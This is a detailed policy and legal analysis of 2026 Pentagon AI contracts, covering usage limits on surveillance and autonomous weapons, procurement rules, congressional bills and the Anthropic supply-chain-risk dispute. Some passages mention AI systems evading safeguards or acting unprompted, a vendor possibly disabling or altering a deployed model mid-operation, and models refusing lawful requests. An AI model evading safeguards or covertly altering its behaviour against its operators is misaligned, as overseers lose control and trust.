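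The main weakness in the ban on domestic surveillance is the word "intentionally". Tillipman, an associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, warned in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that this word "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or controls incidental results. Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign agent's contacts and it returns the movements of fifty Americans. The analyst could say that monitoring Americans was never the purpose, which is how agencies defend incidental collection.

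The first clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman noted could either reinforce the ban or narrow it. On the narrow reading, the Pentagon promises only to avoid surveillance that the law already forbids. She thought that reading fit better with the rest of the agreement, in which the government interprets the law. The reference to purchased data supports the other reading. The listed laws do little to restrict such purchases, so the narrow reading would give that reference almost no effect, and courts generally try to avoid readings that make contract terms pointless.

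Even the word "surveillance" is open to dispute. Laperruque pointed out that the government has long used it to mean collecting information, not searching information it already holds. The second clause helps because it covers the "use" of purchased data, but it describes what the Pentagon "understands" and doesn't add a separate promise. OpenAI could cite that understanding if the Pentagon later adopted a narrower reading, though a direct prohibition would have been simpler.

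Altman said OpenAI had wanted to make the protection of Americans' civil liberties "especially clear". A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

When Axios reported the additions, the parties had not formally signed them. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, but the full signed text is still not public. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a confused record. The government released a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the language. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A separate document, signed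 on February 6, shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of that amendment. OpenAI's account may be right, but it can't be verified without the executed contract.

### Whether the contract fixes today's law

Congress can change the law, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says these changes would not loosen its limits because its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published clauses don't support this claim, with one small exception.

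Lawyers who want a contract to exclude later changes in the law usually write something like "as in effect on the date of this agreement", but no published clause contains such words. The weapons clause depends on what "Department policy requires", without a date, and the other clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the statutes' names. If they determined which version applied, the contract would hold the Pentagon to FISA as it stood before Congress added Section 702, which nobody has suggested.

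The exception is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by its date, January 25, 2023, but only in the sentence on verifying and testing autonomous systems. The Pentagon may therefore have to keep testing to the 2023 standard under this contract. The sentence about human control has no date, so if the department dropped its human-judgment requirement, the most natural reading is that OpenAI's limit would weaken too.

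OpenAI may have an unpublished freezing clause. Tillipman allowed for this in March, when she wrote that the public could not assess how the freeze works without the full agreement. Until OpenAI releases such a clause, readers have no good reason to rely on the claim.

### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, the best known of which is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would not use the company's services. OpenAI wrote that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman's post on X referred to "a follow-on modification" of the existing contract. A modification would be easier, since the two parties could amend their current contract without telling anyone. OpenAI did not publish a clause containing the exclusion, so the affirmation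 could be a contract term or only an assurance.

Laperruque called the exclusion meaningful, given the NSA's history and how much data intelligence agencies buy. He also asked whether it covers joint task forces that include intelligence staff, and whether the NSA could have another Pentagon office run a task on its behalf. The services and regional commands do much of the military's intelligence work, outside the intelligence agencies. The exclusion doesn't clearly cover that work, so the contract's other surveillance clauses still matter.

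### Google's April 2026 agreement

Google signed its classified agreement on April 27, 2026. The company described it as an amendment to its existing Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Next Web reported that the deal lets other software on classified networks send requests to Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Google has confirmed the deal but hasn't published the clauses, so the rest of the wording comes from The Information's report.

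According to The Jerusalem Post's account of that report, the parties agree that the system isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, and "should not be used for" either. The sentence ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally write "shall not" to create a duty, while "should not" more often expresses a recommendation. It is also unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies to both uses or only to weapons. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could conduct domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and still comply with the sentence.

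Google's agreement also gives it no "right to control or veto" lawful government operations, The Decoder reported. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, a difference noted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

Alex Turner, then still at DeepMind, said Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Legal experts made a similar point, according to The Decoder. Google replied that it remains committed to a consensus against using AI for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In that reply, Google stated its own position but did not say whether the Pentagon has a duty to comply. The contract's phrase "the parties agree" might still help Google in court, as evidence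 of what both sides expected. But the critics are more persuasive, because Google has no veto and must adjust its filters, which leaves it little it can enforce.

### The other agreements and later changes

xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose", Fortune (2026) reported in May. The article put OpenAI in the same group, even though OpenAI's contract contains further clauses, so the other four may have negotiated additions too. Amazon's public rule against lethal uses without human control, for instance, would bind the Pentagon only if their contract included it. xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

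The Intercept found that OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a section titled "System Oversight" whose text is entirely redacted. It found no such section in the documents on xAI and Google, but those companies may have oversight terms in their contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released.

OpenAI's March additions are the clearest change to a published limit in 2026. Google's April amendment extended an agreement from the previous November. The Intercept's papers show that the Pentagon also added deliverables to the prototype contracts, but the government redacted their descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether the permitted uses changed. Anthropic's wording now governs little Pentagon work. On September 25, a federal appeals court denied the company's petitions against its supply chain risk designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's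 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, the department had moved most of its classified work to other models.

### Location data on a million Americans

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a year of phone location records on a million Americans from a data broker and uses a model to pick out individuals' movements, such as where a person sleeps and which mosque or clinic they visit. Laperruque cites a similar purchase by US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans.

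The table applies each contract to this purchase, and to a weapon that selects its own targets.

| Contract | Location data | Deciding words | Weapon | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms for Pentagon work | Barred, on the likely meaning | "mass surveillance of Americans" | Barred if lethal | "lethal autonomous warfare" |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Probably permitted | "private information"; "unconstrained" | Unclear | "requires human control" |
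| OpenAI, with March 2 additions | Barred if Americans are the target, otherwise unclear | "deliberate tracking"; "intentionally" | Unclear, as in February | "requires human control" |
| Google, as reported | Unclear, but Google can't veto it | "should not be used for" | Unclear, but Google can't veto it | "should not"; "appropriate" |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as reported | Permitted if lawful | "any lawful purpose" | Permitted if lawful | "any lawful purpose" |

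A million people is "mass" on any ordinary reading, so the Pentagon's best argument under Anthropic's terms would be that analyzing purchased records isn't surveillance. The agency might also describe its project as intelligence collection, some of which the terms allowed. But Amodei gave location records as an example of the surveillance he meant, and a specific ban on surveilling Americans should override a general permission to gather intelligence.

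Under OpenAI's February text, an agency using commercially available records for monitoring could argue that the records aren't "private" and that its internal procedures constrain the monitoring. If the monitoring counted as an intelligence activity, the agency would also need a defined foreign intelligence purpose. But a unit planning a troop deployment in an American city might say that it was not doing intelligence work.

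The March clauses fit the example almost word for word, since the agency is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. To avoid the clauses, the agency would have to describe the task differently. For example, it could ask the model for every phone that came near a foreign consulate and treat the Americans among the results as incidental. The NSA couldn't use OpenAI's model for this without a further agreement, but Special Operations Command probably could, because it isn't an intelligence agency.

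Google could object that the parties had agreed its system "should not" do this analysis. The Pentagon could answer that the analysis is lawful and that Google has no veto over lawful operations. Under the remaining contracts, the only question is whether the analysis is lawful. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted the view that the analysis is "not currently restricted by law or prohibited by law". Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on such purchases and that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning.

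This uncertainty favors the government. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by inrearkansas, argues that a use that is only arguably illegal doesn't breach a "lawful purpose" clause, and that few national security practices are definitely illegal. The argument goes slightly too far, since a court could later find the use unlawful and therefore a breach. But it is right about the practical effect, because a developer can seldom be sure of a breach while the use is going on.

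### A weapon that selects its own targets

A military drone might use a model to find and attack vehicles without checking with an operator. Anthropic's terms bar this if the attacks can kill people. A drone that shot down only unmanned aircraft would be harder to classify, which was part of Michael's complaint.

OpenAI's clause might not prohibit the use of its models in a drone that the Pentagon had approved under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The March additions to the contract don't mention weapons. OpenAI's public red line is stricter than its contract on this point, but the company says its models couldn't be used in such a drone anyway because it supplies them only through the cloud, not on devices in the field.

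Google's sentence is broader than OpenAI's in one respect. It includes "target selection", so it could cover a model in a data center that chooses targets for a separate weapon. But it is only a recommendation, and it allows this use with "appropriate" human oversight without defining "appropriate". For xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, the phrase "any lawful purpose" leaves the limits to the law and, in practice, to the Pentagon's own directive.

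### What a developer can do about a breach

OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms, "as with any contract", and names no other remedy. It has not published a termination clause. But under the standard procurement rules, Tillipman explains, the government can end a contract for its own convenience, while the contractor typically has to keep working during a dispute and claim compensation afterwards.

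Those rules may not apply here. According to The Decoder, the four awards of July 2025 were prototype "Other Transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract outside the standard procurement rules. As of March, OpenAI had not revealed which form its classified deal took, but Biddle's documents suggest that the deal expanded the 2025 prototype agreement, which would make it an Other Transaction too. The Contract Disputes Act, which governs disputes under ordinary federal contracts, doesn't cover such agreements, so OpenAI's rights would depend on what it negotiated. It could have obtained stronger remedies than usual, or none.

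Suspension would suit a disputed use better than termination, because the developer could stop one activity without withdrawing the whole system. No published clause gives any developer the right to do this. OpenAI could get a similar result if its safety stack blocked a request, but Tillipman asked whether OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards or the Pentagon's right to use the system "for all lawful purposes" would prevail if the blocked use was lawful. The published text doesn't resolve this, though the redacted "System Oversight" section might.

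Under the reported terms, Google has no veto and must help change its filters on request. It may have a right to terminate the contract, but the reported clauses don't include one. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the "should not" sentence creates no duty, so violating it would not be a breach that justifies ending the contract. The remedies in the xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia agreements are not public.

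Anthropic had the firmest prohibitions but was poorly placed to enforce them. The court called its usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically, and the parties that had agreed to it were the Pentagon's platform partners. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. That would have allowed an orderly separation but would not have stopped a breach already under way.

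The government might not have let Anthropic end the military's use of Claude. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. According to the report, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

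## Government rules and bills on AI vendors' terms

A developer that wants a federal contract to include limits on use has to write them within the government's purchasing rules. In 2026 the Trump administration rewrote several of those rules, leaving vendors less room to set limits. Members of Congress have proposed limits of their own, but none had become law by early December.

### The ordinary rule for commercial software

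The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long required agencies to buy commercial software under the license the seller customarily offers the public. An agency may depart from that license if the license conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the agency's needs. The Pentagon's supplement to the regulation contains a similar rule.

Federal law rules out only a few standard license terms. For example, a seller's license might require the customer to cover the seller's legal losses without limit. An agency can't promise that because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids it to commit money Congress hasn't appropriated. A ban on surveillance doesn't conflict with federal law in this way. Software licenses contain many restrictions, and agencies accept most of them.

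The exception for the agency's needs matters more because the agency decides what it needs. If the Pentagon concludes that it needs a model for every lawful purpose, a license that prohibits some lawful uses does not meet its needs, and it can demand other terms or buy elsewhere. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth reached that conclusion for the whole department.

### The January 2026 memorandum

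In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The order deepened a disagreement with Anthropic that ended in court.

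Because the order covers "any" such contract, it applies to Palantir and other platform partners as well as the developers. A partner that had accepted Anthropic's usage policy would have to grant the Pentagon rights that Anthropic had withheld, so it would need to renegotiate or switch models.

The memorandum is less clear about refusals that come from a model's training. Hegseth separately ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, but declining to pick targets isn't untruthful. A developer could therefore accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests. The Pentagon would presumably object that such a model isn't what it ordered.

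Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. That slightly overstates the change, because Directive 3000.09 still sets special requirements for autonomous weapons. But the memorandum creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", and it lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The directive is non-statutory, and Hegseth did not say whether the board could waive it. A waiver could also weaken OpenAI's weapons clause, which depends partly on department policy.

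Other parts of the strategy make it harder to negotiate limits. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A developer that wants to revisit terms whenever it releases a more capable model would struggle to meet that schedule.

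The Pentagon has obtained most of what the memorandum asked for from its largest suppliers. Toh and Mullins observe that the deals it made after the break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. The wording differs between deals, though, which suggests that the department still had no standard clause in May, two months before its deadline.

OpenAI's contract contains further limits on surveillance and weapons. It conflicts with Hegseth's order only if those limits go beyond existing law, and several critics suspect they just restate the law.

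In October, the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders new guidance on buying AI. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the guidance was meant to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which are separate from usage limits. Outsiders can't tell how many of the department's smaller AI contracts now contain an "any lawful use" clause.

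### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump issued a memorandum that covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems. Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that the military depends on. The agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

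This requirement concerns what a vendor can do, whereas Hegseth's concerned what a vendor's terms forbid. A contract clause prohibiting mass surveillance doesn't enable anyone to switch off a model, so section 2(c) could allow it even though it would violate the January order. A filter that the developer controls, such as OpenAI's safety stack, is more likely to violate section 2(c), because blocking a general's request arguably prevents use. OpenAI could answer that blocking one request doesn't prevent use of the system, and the text supports either reading.

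Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. They may terminate for default, which treats the contractor as having failed to perform and can leave it liable for the government's extra costs. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't define a pattern of conduct, so a developer can't know in advance whether insisting on a red line in several negotiations would count.

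The memorandum is the clearest public statement of how intelligence agencies should treat vendors' limits. Section 4(a) gave the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon and the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing processes so they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. Having several suppliers weakens each one's bargaining position, because an agency can move work away from a developer whose terms it dislikes. The White House also promised a classified annex, which may contain more specific purchasing terms.

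The memorandum does bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". But the ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal, and section 7(c) prevents anyone from enforcing the memorandum in court. Trump also rescinded President Joe Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that listed prohibited uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. The loss of that list matters more under "any lawful use" contracts than it would have when vendors still set their own limits.

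Section 3(a) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The effect of OpenAI's weapons clause could therefore change every year without an amendment.

### The budget office's purchasing guidance

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets purchasing policy for ordinary government AI and has been more relaxed about vendors' policies. Its main AI memoranda, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing, date from April 2025. They address topics including risk assessments, data rights and dependence on a single supplier, but do not cover national security systems.

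In December 2025, OMB added guidance to carry out Trump's order against "ideological" AI. The guidance imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on vendors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Agencies must obtain certain documents from the vendor of a language model, including its acceptable-use policy. OMB thus treated the policy as useful information about the product, but a month later Hegseth treated it as a defect.

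### The General Services Administration clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government, including military buyers, can order from. On March 6, 2026, it proposed a clause for its AI contracts that resembled Hegseth's order and in some ways went further. Paragraph (d)(2) of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required the vendor to grant an irrevocable license for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The clause would also have barred the AI system from refusing a task based on the vendor's "discretionary policies".

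GSA added that this would not require retraining a model or changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A vendor could therefore have kept the refusals it had trained into the model, but it would have had to remove a separate filter that enforced its own policy. Developers with strict policies might have responded by training more of their limits into their models. Weights are far harder to adjust than filters, so the clause could have made refusals blunter and harder to correct.

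The clause would also have overridden any conflicting vendor policy or commercial agreement. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that this included commercial licensing terms and a seller's terms of service. Paragraph (j) let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the license for a particular order, so an agency that was content with Anthropic's limits could have accepted them. But the draft still reversed the ordinary rule, because the government's license would apply unless the agency agreed to something else, and a vendor would have to ask for each exception.

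The data provisions also affected enforcement. The vendor's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary, and the vendor could not use it to inform its "operations or other business decisions". If a vendor learned from an agency's prompts that the agency was breaking the vendor's terms, suspending service might have counted as a forbidden use of those prompts.

Advocacy groups and industry objected to the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, acknowledged in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that the "any lawful use" standard "may sound reasonable", but expressed "grave concerns" about the proposal. Contractors disliked the license mainly because it was so broad.

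In June, GSA published a revised draft that limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license (PSC 2026). Under this draft, an agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could not use the same license to profile the people who asked them, even if profiling were lawful. But the agency writes the scope of work, so an order for "data analysis" would restrict very little.

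GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that by then the debate had mostly shifted from usage limits to "unbiased AI principles", open-source models and subcontractors' duties. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the final clause, 552.239-7001, at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists the changes since June and does not mention a return to the "any lawful" license, so GSA probably kept the narrower version. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment will follow, but GSA had not set dates for it as of October.

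The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. This precedence matters less than it did in March, when the license covered every lawful purpose and almost any usage limit conflicted with it. If the license covers only the work in the order, a ban on mass surveillance conflicts with it only if the order calls for surveillance.

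The government still has some leverage over vendors because it may suspend its use of a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). An official who disliked a model's refusals might describe them that way. The clause also protects information about how the government uses a model if that information reveals nonpublic activities. A developer would need this kind of information to detect a breach.

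### Autonomous weapons in the Senate defense bill

Congress's annual defense authorization act sets policy for the Pentagon and is the most likely route for new military AI law. The fiscal 2027 bills are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee approved its own the following week by a vote of 18 to 9.

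The Senate text would write the central standard of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into statute. It would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something fails. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to follow set testing criteria and keep a repository of failures and near misses.

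These requirements would not write Anthropic's red line into law. The drone described earlier, which finds and attacks vehicles without checking with an operator, could be legal if a person was able to watch it and call it off. The association notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Enforcement also looks weak because the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check the systems, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

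The bill would still narrow the uses permitted by every contract with an "any lawful use" term, including those of companies that never asked for limits. It would also strengthen OpenAI's weapons clause, because a statutory duty to let an operator stop a weapon is much closer to a requirement of human control than the directive's current wording.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, added part of this language. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that his amendment would effectively override Trump's June memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. This overstates the conflict, because Trump ordered an update to the directive but didn't order the Pentagon to remove people from the kill chain. The amendment would set a statutory minimum that Hegseth couldn't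 weaken by rewriting the directive.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text comes mainly from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts come from one that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly still voted against the whole defense bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran.

### Nuclear launch and domestic surveillance

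The Senate bill's one flat prohibition would bar the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A June 2 bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out of the Senate bill. Neither measure covers the conventional weapons at issue in Anthropic's dispute.

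The committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, which include bills from Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin. Legislation would do the most to strengthen a red line on surveillance, because existing law covers purchased data poorly. The committee's most detailed provisions instead cover weapons, where the Pentagon already had a policy.

The House bill could affect vendors' terms less directly. Section 803 would limit which acquisition-regulation clauses apply to commercial products, and section 877 would speed up earlier commercial-buying reforms, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Having fewer mandatory clauses usually helps sellers keep their standard licenses. But the Pentagon could still negotiate for "any lawful use" terms in individual contracts, as it did with OpenAI and Google.

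The defense bill was unfinished in early December 2026. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to it by its Senate bill number, and lawmakers were debating additions into December. The House and Senate have to agree on one text, so they could still change or drop the provisions on autonomous weapons.

### The October bill on frontier AI contractors

Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill in October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The July 2025 awards had ceilings of $200 million each, so the rules would probably cover the large developers if the threshold applies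 to a deal's ceiling and not just the money spent.

Those companies would report on their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and "concerning" model behavior, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would certify every 90 days that the information is still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

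Gillibrand presented the bill as a response to the Pentagon deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". But its reporting rules would require developers to give the Pentagon much more information about their models, without requiring the Pentagon to tell developers or the public how it uses them. The bill also would not change vendors' red lines.

The table shows how the administration's rules and the proposals in Congress would affect a limit that a vendor wants to impose.

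| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a vendor's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's memorandum, January | In force | Excludes limits beyond the law from Pentagon AI contracts |
| NSPM-11, June | In force | Targets a vendor's power to block or disable a system |
| OMB guidance, 2025 | In force for ordinary government AI | Leaves limits in place but requires disclosure of the usage policy |
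| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Mandatory in new contracts since October 19 | Overrides vendor terms that conflict with it |
| S. 4784, autonomous weapons | Approved in committee, not law | Would enact a weaker version of the weapons red line |
| S. 4784, nuclear launch | Approved in committee, not law | Would enact a full ban on one use |
| Schiff and Slotkin bills | Introduced, not law | Would protect against domestic surveillance more specifically than S. 4784 |
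| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Introduced in October | Would require reports only |

### The European Union's exemption

The European Union has gone further than the United States in banning particular uses of AI by law. Its AI Act of 2024 prohibits practices such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. But Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. National law, international law and the contract therefore govern a European army's use of a model, much as they do in the United States. If the same system is also used for ordinary policing, the act applies to that use.

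## The Anthropic dispute and the court records it produced

Anthropic is the only developer known to have kept limits that the Pentagon told it to drop. The government tried to force it to drop them, and the two lawsuits that followed put emails, memoranda and sworn statements on the public record. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed much of the dispute's history among the facts that neither side disputed.

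### Surveillance requests in 2025

The friction began in 2025, when contractors for federal law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, wanted to use Claude for surveillance tasks that Anthropic's policy barred. The company refused to make an exception, and by September its refusals had irritated the White House. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, already resented Anthropic's support for AI regulation. In October, he accused the company of spreading fear to get rules that favored it.

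The government nevertheless kept buying from Anthropic. In August, a month after the Pentagon award, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to supply Claude to all three branches of government. The Pentagon's records contain no supply chain concern about Anthropic from before March 2026.

### The talks over GenAI.mil

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it could join GenAI.mil only if it replaced its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines.

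Amodei argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. Better models could resolve the objection about weapons, but they would make the gap in surveillance law matter more.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he gave an interview on the subject to the New York Times on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". But the private emails between Amodei and Michael stayed courteous. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the disagreement reached the press.

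### A question about a military operation

An Anthropic executive, whom the Pentagon has not named, commented to one of the department's operational software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael said in a sworn statement that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law, ethics or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and before the end of February Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

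Lin did not name the operation either. It may be the US intervention in Venezuela, where Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude.

The comment was important to the Pentagon's case. Michael presented it as the last in a series of events that had turned a business negotiation into a national security threat. A commander could reasonably worry that a supplier who asks questions during an operation will later try to interfere. But Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and couldn't control a deployed model, so it could do little except ask.

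### The ultimatum and the refusal

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or open to tampering. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

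Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to supply goods for national defense.

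Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. The government could partly answer that the more the military depends on a product, the more harm an unreliable supplier can do. That would explain why the Pentagon wanted full control of Claude, but it's a poor reason to make a suspected saboteur keep supplying software.

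Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

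Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order barred Amazon, a Pentagon supplier, from hosting Claude for any customer, including banks and schools.

Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration removed Claude from its shared AI platform, and the State Department told staff to drop Anthropic even where it was only a subcontractor. The Treasury and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons followed within days. Trump's order also covered agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

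### The formal designation

The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth announced the decision. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the next business day, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat if the company thought someone had crossed a red line. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations, and became hostile in the press.

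Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice the next day but did not see the reasoning until after it had sued. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all department systems within 180 days. He also applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

Michael sent his "very close" email about a new contract on the morning of March 4. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a memorandum from two days earlier, in which Michael had called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. An official can keep negotiating in the hope of removing a risk he has reported, but the risk Michael had described was that the supplier might secretly tamper with its product, and new contract language wouldn't stop a company willing to do that.

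### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. One of them, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from the 2011 defense authorization act and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Congress defined the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

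Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the head of any federal agency a similar power. Its definition of risk is broader: the risk can come from "any person", not just an adversary, and includes the possibility that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. The agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but can act first when there is an urgent national security need.

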